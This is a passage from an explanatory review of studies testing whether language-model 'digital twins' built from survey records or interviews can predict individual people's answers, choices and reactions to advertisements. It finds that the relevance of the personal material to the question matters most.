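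It is hard to say how much better the twins could have done, because there are no retests of the 164 new outcomes to show how consistently people would repeat their answers. The available retest accuracy, 0.817, comes from the same panel but different tasks.

### A prior that personal data shift too little

Peng and colleagues explain the results with an idea from Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster starts with a prior expectation and updates it as evidence arrives. The model's prior is what it would answer without knowing anything about the person. The record should move this answer toward the person's own. In a simplified form:

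twin's answer = (1 − w) × generic answer + w × answer suggested by the record

Suppose the generic answer is 5 and the answer based on the person's record is 2. If the record has a weight w of 0.2, the twin answers 4.4. If w is this small for everyone, the twins' answers cluster around the generic one.

The twins' answers did vary less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers also measured how far the answers of full-record twins were from three other sets of answers, as a share of the scale:

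| Distance from the full-record twin to | Average |
|---|---|
| The demographics-only twin | 0.132 |
| The model's generic answer | 0.175 |
| The person | 0.252 |

A twin's answers were thus closer to those the model would give for anyone than to those of the person it represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes a similar pattern in predictions of answers to personality questionnaires. Many models' predictions stayed close to typical scores or to the model's own default answers, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 came closest to predicting individuals, but only for some traits.

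A weight that is too small explains the lack of variety, but it can't explain the low correlation by itself. If the model moved every answer in the right direction but only a fifth of the way, the order of the people and the correlation would stay the same, apart from rounding. A correlation of 0.197 means that many shifts are also in the wrong direction or of the wrong relative size. The record may lack the relevant information, or the model may use it badly.

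To separate these possibilities, Peng and colleagues trained decision trees on the same records, together with other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even with 650 training participants, the trees' average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had no such answers but matched trees trained on about 180 participants. Much of the limit therefore seems to come from the records, which contain little information relevant to these outcomes. More training participants might still raise the trees' correlation, since 650 people are few for learning which of 500 answers matter.

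Making the twins' answers more varied would not alone improve predictions of individuals. Suppose the twins had the same average and spread as people, but their answers still had a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the people they represent. Their mean squared error would be 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 times the variance of the human answers, whereas predicting the average for everyone would give an error equal to that variance. Twins with a realistic spread would do better than the average only if the correlation exceeded 0.5. Peng and colleagues propose the spread as a benchmark for progress, which makes sense for simulating a population, but twins can meet it while becoming worse at predicting individuals.

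### Does closeness to a demographic prediction prove stereotyping?

Peng and colleagues interpret the short distance between the answers of the full-record twin and the demographics-only twin as stereotyping. But both twins use the same model, and the full record begins with the same 14 demographic answers that the demographics-only twin receives, so their answers should be similar even if the model uses the rest of the record sensibly.

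A perfect forecaster could produce the same pattern. Let d be the best possible prediction from demographics, f the best possible prediction from the full record, and y the person's answer. Averaged over people, the squared distances add up:

(y − d)² = (y − f)² + (f − d)²

If the rest of the record explains 10% of the variation that demographics leave unexplained, f − d accounts for 10% of that variation and y − f for 90%. The full prediction is then much closer to the demographic prediction than to the person, although it contains no stereotype. It would be closer to the person only if the additional answers explained more than half of the remaining variation, and in the decision trees they explained far less. Peng and colleagues measured absolute distances, so this formula doesn't apply exactly, but the same problem arises.

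One of the 19 studies, which asked whether the government should regulate fees and surcharges, provides more direct evidence. Conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did among both the participants and the twins, but the liberals' twins supported it more than the liberals themselves did. The overlap between the prompts can't explain this exaggeration, because the comparison is between the simulated difference between groups and the real one. In another study, nearly all the twins answered that their father's education had ended with high school. This is a clear case of flattening, although it doesn't show which personal details caused it.

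Removing the demographics from the records, or replacing them with another participant's, would test how much the twins depend on them. Wang, Shan and Ku did this with twins built from eight earlier survey answers, and the predictions mostly followed the demographic profile even when it belonged to someone else. The result may differ with 500 answers. When Park and colleagues repeated the distance test with both interviews and survey answers, their simulations agreed more often with the person than with the demographic prediction.

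### Whose answers the twins predicted better

Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The researchers found this by training another set of decision trees to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. They suggest that the model's training text may represent some of these groups better.

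The score may favor moderates, because if twins tend to answer near the middle of a scale, they will be closer to people who do the same. In the interview study, which counts only exact matches, the simulations based on interviews were least accurate for moderates. People also differ in how consistently they answer. In the interview study, those with the least education and the lowest incomes were hardest to predict, but their own answers also changed the most over two weeks. Peng and colleagues could not check for this because they had no retest of the new outcomes.

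Some errors were common across the twins. Their answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less objection to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Their answers also showed too much knowledge and were, for example, far more accurate about fees and surcharges. An error that shifts every twin's answer by the same amount leaves the correlation between twins and participants unchanged but makes the average wrong, so it matters most to researchers who simulate groups.

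People who use twins may find such errors hard to anticipate. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the effects of five experiments on participants and on twins. The 95% confidence interval of their predictions contained the actual effect in all five experiments for the participants but in only two for the twins.

### Other models and shorter records

Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. None did significantly better than GPT-4.1. More capable models than these are now available, and they might do better.

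Additional training didn't help either. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to fill in participants' original 500 answers, without showing it any answers from the new studies. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model already trained on 10 million choices from psychological experiments. Centaur was more accurate than the original Llama model but less accurate than GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned model in the interview study was more successful, but it had been trained on other participants' answers to the questions being predicted.

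Part of the original weakness was random variation in the twins' answers. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to 0, which makes its answers less random, raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752. This was the best result in the comparison.

Shortening the record by 90% made no significant difference. The shorter version left out some of the experiments and replaced individual answers with scores and percentiles. For example, 44 answers to a personality test became five lines such as "score_extraversion = 2.125 (26th percentile)". Most of the detail in the original answers was evidently unnecessary for these outcomes, and the shorter version takes much less computation to use.

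*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* proposes a more selective method for predicting whether a person would buy a product at a given price. It learns which of the person's answers should influence the prediction, in which direction and under what conditions. The learned rules could keep an irrelevant personality score from affecting a prediction about detergent, but they have to be learned separately for each task.

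### Why the interview study found larger gains

The two studies seem to disagree about whether extensive personal material helps predict individuals. They differ in so many ways that their main figures can't be compared directly.

| | Twin study | Interview study |
|---|---|---|
| Personal material | Answers to 500 questions, mostly from personality tests | Interview, survey answers or both |
| What the model predicts | 164 outcomes in 19 studies, many of them new | Standard survey questions, personality and economic games |
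| Main model | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Demographic baseline | 14 attributes | 5 attributes |
| Main accuracy score | Closeness on the answer scale | Exact matches on the GSS |
| Main personality correlation | Not a separate result | Across traits for one person |
| Retest | Different tasks | The same questions |

The two studies disagree less when compared on the same measures. Park and colleagues' interview study reports errors for personality and economic games that can be converted to Peng and colleagues' accuracy score, and it also reports correlations across people.

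| Outcome | Accuracy with demographics | Accuracy with rich material | Correlation with rich material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, from interviews | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Economic games, from interviews | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| The 19 twin studies, from full records | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.197 |

By this measure, even the interview's clear benefit for personality looks small. The results for the games resemble those of the twin study, with no gain in accuracy and a low correlation. The first two rows share the same people, interviews and model, so the choice of outcome alone can produce a larger difference than the one between the studies. But the scoring method doesn't explain everything, because on GSS questions with ordered answers, the interview-based simulations reached a correlation across people of 0.57. The method used for this figure usually gives somewhat higher values than an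 ordinary correlation, but 0.57 is still far above 0.197.

Using interviews instead of questionnaires probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since survey answers helped as much as interviews on the GSS. A questionnaire can be as useful as a two-hour interview if it covers the right topics.

The choice of model doesn't explain the gap either. The interview's advantage over demographics was about the same with GPT-4o as with Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models brought no clear improvement in the twin study. The difference in demographic baselines probably doesn't matter much. GPT-4o was less than two points more accurate with the longer list of background facts in Park and colleagues' original demographic prompt than with the five attributes, although the longer list left out age, party and ideology.

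The most plausible explanation is how closely the personal material relates to the question. In the interview study's survey condition, the model could draw on the person's answers to similar GSS questions, and GPT-4o became less accurate when the researchers removed them. A Twin-2K-500 record mostly describes personality and thinking skills, while many of the new studies asked about particular products, policies or situations. The twins' correlations were higher on outcomes that measured personality or cognition, which the records cover in detail, and lower on political outcomes, where the records contain little beyond party and ideology. These comparisons are tentative because only six outcomes measured personality and only 12 were political.

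The decision trees in the two studies allow a rough comparison. The twins matched the correlation of trees trained on about 180 people, and the interview-based simulations were about as accurate as trees trained on 200. If the models used the information they had about equally well, the difference in their results comes from how much the material revealed about the answers. But on accuracy the twins matched trees trained on only 75 people, so the two studies agree only partially.

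In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the same explanation another way. They first reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that twins could reproduce average effects but contained little information about which people differed from the average. Because many of the tasks had no obvious link to demographics or personality, they added a study of what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, for which a person's party is directly relevant. Newer models and richer information improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers a researcher would need. Relevance to the topic may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

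The published evidence can't separate the effects of the material's relevance and the questions' difficulty. An answer about an unfamiliar product may be hard to predict because the record mentions nothing similar, or because the person has no settled opinion and would answer differently the next day. To separate these effects, researchers could ask the Twin-2K-500 participants the GSS questions, give the interview participants the 19 new studies, and retest both groups.

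## Interviews tested on moral dilemmas and consumer choices

Even a long interview about a person's values may not cover the decision a researcher wants to predict. In *Adaptive Interviewing for Persona Simulation in LLMs*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model conduct such interviews with 46 adults, asking about their character and motives. They then asked GPT-5 to predict how each person would answer 25 dilemmas, and the interviews made almost no difference.

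| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to ten core questions | 39.5% |
| Full interview, with follow-up questions | 40.0% |
| Summary of the interview, written by a model | 38.8% |
| *Majority answer for everyone, without GPT-5* | 40.7% |

### An hour of questions about character

Participants typed their answers in an interview that lasted about an hour. The interviewing model asked ten open questions on themes from personality psychology, such as fears, stress, conflicts between values, and boundaries in relationships. It was instructed to ask for concrete stories. After reading all ten answers, it wrote a few follow-up questions about whatever seemed unclear or characteristic.

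Participants also took two personality tests and answered the dilemmas. They chose an option in 17 dilemmas, placed themselves on a scale in seven, and ranked several options in one. The topics included dividing money, giving up a useful service to protect privacy, choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and dealing with a suspect when the evidence is weak.

The researchers worked with a group of 20 people and then a group of 26. The second group also answered follow-up questions that were the same for everyone, so the researchers could compare these with the adaptive ones.

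### What the confidence intervals exclude

The full interview raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points over no information, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 4.1. The true effect could therefore be anything from a small loss to a gain of about one dilemma in 25. The interval excludes a gain close to the nine points that two-hour interviews added on the General Social Survey, where the baseline simulation already had five facts about the person.

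Adding adaptive follow-up questions to the ten core answers raised accuracy by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.7. The adaptive questions also showed no clear advantage over fixed ones. In the second group, accuracy was 40.2% with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with fixed ones, but the fixed ones did better for 14 of the 26 people.

These intervals come from resampling the participants, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas. Another set of 25 dilemmas might favor the interview more or less. Compared with no information, the interview lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in the first group but raised it by 3.7 points in the second.

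DeepSeek-V4 Pro showed a similar result to GPT-5, scoring 35.7% with the full interview and 37.2% without any information. With the interview, it was 5.0 points less accurate than the majority answer, and the interval for this difference (1.7 to 8.2 points) excludes zero.

On the seven questions with a scale, the interview made large errors more common. GPT-5 came within one point of the participant's answer 81% of the time with no information and 68% of the time with the full interview. This may be because the transcript led it to choose the middle of the scale less often.

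### Was the information missing, or did the model overlook it?

Su and colleagues audited the transcripts in two ways, using the 782 person-question pairs from the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main auditor for both audits, with a language model from another family as a check.

In the blind audit, the auditor didn't know the participants' answers. It looked for passages that favored one option and found some in 404 of the 782 cases. In 287 of these, the passages showed only a general disposition. In 108, they showed a clearly applicable value or habit, and in only nine cases the person said something explicit about that kind of situation.

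The evidence predicted the correct answers poorly. An auditor answering from these passages alone would have been right in about 35% of the cases with evidence, or 18.0% of all 782 cases. GPT-5's accuracy was 41.0% where the auditor found no evidence and 44.4% where it found an explicit statement.

In the informed audit, the auditor had the participant's answer and examined all 453 of GPT-5's errors on these questions. In 85% of them, no interview passage distinguished the participant's choice from the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had missed a relevant passage, failed to combine several, or reasoned badly from the passages it used. The second auditor put the share without a distinguishing passage higher, at 90.5%, though the two auditors agreed only moderately on how to classify the errors.

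Hindsight probably didn't inflate the 85% figure, because knowing the answer should make supporting passages easier to find. The blind audit found evidence more often because a passage counted if it favored any option, including the wrong one.

The audits also suggest a different explanation for an earlier result. A previous version of the paper, based on the first 20 participants, reported that GPT-5 was more accurate when it cited an answer to a follow-up question (45.5%) than when it cited only the core answers (39.3%), and concluded that follow-ups help when the model uses them. With all 46 participants, the figures are 44.5% and 39.7%. But the majority answer, which uses no transcript, is also more accurate in the cases where GPT-5 cited a follow-up (47.5%) than in those where it cited only the core answers (40.2%), so GPT-5 seems to have cited follow-ups mainly on easier questions.

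### A trait doesn't settle a decision

In one of the dilemmas, a friend repeatedly cancels plans. The participant's possible responses include talking it over to repair the friendship, and withdrawing or setting a boundary.

Suppose Marisol Hernandez, the invented bus driver from Pueblo, had to choose between talking to a friend who doesn't turn up and no longer making plans with that friend. In her interview, she remembers the women from the parish who brought food for three weeks when her brother was sick. A reader could reasonably conclude that she values people who turn up when it matters. That trait could lead her to talk to the friend, because she takes friendship seriously, or to stop making plans, because the friend is unreliable. She also left the church after her divorce without confronting anybody, which hints that she tends to withdraw, but she may treat a friend differently from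 a congregation.

Each response fits the trait. Her choice depends on how she weighs the friendship against her irritation in this case, which the interview doesn't show. An account of what she did about the last unreliable friend might show it.

An interviewer can elicit traits by asking what someone is generally like or cares about, or decisions by asking what they did, or would do, when two things they care about conflict. Most people value both loyalty and self-respect, so learning that Hernandez does too hardly distinguishes her from other people.

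When a transcript doesn't show what the participant would choose, the model tends to predict a conventional answer. In the case of the unreliable friend, GPT-5 predicted that participants who chose to withdraw or set a boundary would instead talk to the friend and try to repair the friendship. In the legal dilemma, it followed strict procedure and released the suspect where participants were more cautious.

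The same transcripts did help GPT-5 identify personality types. Participants reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories, and GPT-5 gave its top two guesses for each person. With the ten core answers, one of the two guesses was right for 15 of the 46 people. Adding the adaptive follow-ups raised this to 25, a gain of 21.7 percentage points with a wide interval of 4.3 to 39.1.

The follow-ups therefore contained information about the participants, but not the kind that predicts their choices in dilemmas. People describe themselves in both the interview and a personality test, so someone who tells the interviewer that they need time alone has nearly answered a test question about introversion. But the gain didn't extend to the Big Five traits. When the researchers divided each trait into high and low, the follow-ups improved the match by only 1.3 points, with an interval from −5.2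 to 7.8.

### How predictable were the participants?

The researchers didn't repeat the dilemmas later, so there is no test-retest agreement to compare with the 40%.

Five pairs of dilemmas roughly measure how consistent the participants were. Each pair poses a similar conflict twice, with the options reordered or the scale reversed. Participants took the same stance on both questions in only 32.6% of cases, about the rate expected from unrelated answers if each question had three equally popular stances. The paired questions differ in their details, so a person can have good reasons for answering them differently. Still, a general stance such as "privacy comes first" evidently had little influence on these choices.

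GPT-5 was more consistent than the people it represented. It took the same stance in 48.3% of pairs when given the full interview and in 60.0% when given no information. This consistency is a disadvantage if people's choices depend on details of the situation.

The study has other limits. Its participants were a small convenience sample. Forty-one were under 30, and about half of all participants lived in China and half in North America. The researchers adapted the dilemmas from psychological research, and nobody has established how well these versions measure stable differences between people. Participants answered the dilemmas after the interview, so an hour of reflection may have influenced their answers.

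The interview was about half as long as the one in the study of 1,052 people, and a longer one might have covered more relevant topics. But participants with longer transcripts were no easier to predict, so length alone seems unlikely to help. One of the researchers also asked an assistant with months of their conversations in its memory to predict their 25 answers. It scored 38.8%, while GPT-5 scored 50.0% with no information and 62.8% with the interview. This is one person's result, and the assistant had seen material from the study, but it fits the view that months of conversation can still omit what a decision depends on.

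### Reactions to advertisements

Market researchers face the same problem when they use customer interviews about a product to predict reactions to a new advertisement. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US-style home-improvement customers to two kinds of interview about windows and doors.

All 293 participants owned a home and had a household income of at least $75,000. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them follow-up questions, while the other 154 recorded spoken answers to a fixed set of open-ended questions.

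The adaptive interviews produced 952 words per person, compared with 609, and revealed more customer needs. The researchers then gave a Gemini model either the person's demographics alone or a full record, and asked it to predict reactions to two mailers, two commercials and two sets of marketing claims. For the ratings, accuracy is the distance-based score used for digital twins. For the claims, the table shows how many pairs the model ordered as the person did, converted from the published rank correlations.

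| Interview | Ratings: demographics | Ratings: full record | Claims: demographics | Claims: full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 0.726 | 0.742 | 63% | 67% |
| Adaptive questions | 0.731 | 0.743 | 66% | 67% |

The full record clearly improved both predictions for people who had answered fixed questions. For people who had adaptive interviews, neither gain was statistically significant. The difference between the two groups' gains wasn't significant either, so the result doesn't show that follow-up questions do harm, only that the extra material brought no visible benefit. The full record also included answers to four questionnaires, on subjects such as price consciousness, so some of the gains may have come from those answers rather than the interview.

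Adding the person's reaction to a similar advertisement helped much more. When the model also received someone's ratings of one commercial and their reasons, it predicted their ratings of the other commercial better, and the same method worked for the mailers. Accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, which is a 0.18-point reduction in average error on the five-point scale. The full record had reduced the error by 0.05 points compared with demographics.

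The method didn't clearly help the model predict how people ranked the claims. Someone who rates one commercial generously will probably rate another generously too, but knowing their favorite claim in one set doesn't help much in predicting how they will weigh different claims in another. The model ordered 81% of the pairs correctly only when it received the person's own explanation of the ranking it had to predict, so that result doesn't count as a real prediction.

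Deng and colleagues also compared the reasons people and their twins gave. People tended to react quickly to what they saw in a mailer or commercial, while the twins gave more analytical explanations. An interview that asks people to reflect on past purchases may contain little about these quick reactions.

*Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) found a similar weakness in simulated evaluations of new AI product concepts. Wang and Siu interviewed knowledge workers in depth about how they work, then compared the simulated evaluations with real ones. The simulations approximated the overall distribution of responses but failed to reproduce those of the specific person interviewed. A company could therefore use them to estimate the range of users' opinions about a concept, but not to predict which users will like it.

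### More answers about the same topic

Interviews do better when the questions stay on the topic being tested. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, had a chatbot interview 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. Models then had to infer a person's current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would increase their support for cameras. They also had to predict how the person's opinion would change under a new condition, such as keeping the footage for only two days.

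| What GPT-4o received | Current beliefs | Changed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| *Majority answer, without GPT-4o* | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| *The people themselves, 14 days later* | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For inferring a person's current beliefs, an interview with that person on a different topic was no more useful than demographics. The figures for changed opinions count near misses as correct, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The retest covers only 13 people. The beliefs came from the same conversation as the answers in the prompt, which probably made them easier to infer.

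Giving the model more answers on the same topic helped little. Going from five answers to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, but the intervals were wide and the gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For changed opinions, accuracy stayed within one point however many answers the model received. People's current views don't reveal what would change their minds, much as their traits don't reveal what they will choose.

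### People the model already knows

The largest collection of interviews covers public figures, who are already well documented. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected 671,424 questions and answers from published interviews with 1,000 of them, an average of 11.5 hours per person. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 material from older interviews and tested the model on newer ones.

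The main comparison covers 100 of these people. With only a name, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about facts from the newer interviews. With 1,000 earlier answers in the prompt, it reached 89.3%. These names identify celebrities the model already has information about, unlike a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", which doesn't identify a particular person. For a private person, the transcript has to supply nearly all of that information.

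The interviews still helped. The share of free-text answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged to contradict known facts fell from 19.9% with a name to 12.4% with 1,000 earlier answers. The benefits persisted on interviews from after GPT-4.1's training data ends, so memorized transcripts can't fully explain them, although celebrities often repeat stories from earlier interviews.

Relevance mattered here as well. The simulated replies resembled the real ones more closely when the researchers selected 100 earlier answers to similar questions than when they used 100 random answers. Two of three judges also rated these replies closer to the real ones than replies based on 1,000 answers in chronological order, and the third rated the two about equal. The 1,000 answers were better for factual questions, where wide coverage helps.

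All of these tests measure whether a model can reproduce what someone said in public, not whether it can predict what they would choose, so success in *InterviewSim* doesn't conflict with failure on the dilemmas.

### Which questions an interview can inform

An interview is most useful for facts about a person's life, how they describe themselves, and their opinions on topics it covered. In these cases, the person has often stated the answer or something close to it. The results from the two-hour interviews also fit this pattern, since those interviews helped with survey answers but not with economic games.

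A researcher who wants to predict a decision should check whether the interview covers the conflict involved. To predict whether Hernandez would turn down a better-paid route to stay with the children she knows, the interviewer could ask what she did the last time the school district offered her a different route, and what would have changed her mind. Learning that she is caring and short of money would help little. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the benefit of a similar advertisement supports this approach for ratings, but the results for claims suggest that it may not work for choices between specific alternatives.

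None of these studies gave the same people two interviews, one about their character and one about comparable past decisions. Comparing the two interviews and retesting the decisions would show how much of the failure on dilemmas comes from asking the wrong questions and how much comes from choices that people wouldn't repeat.
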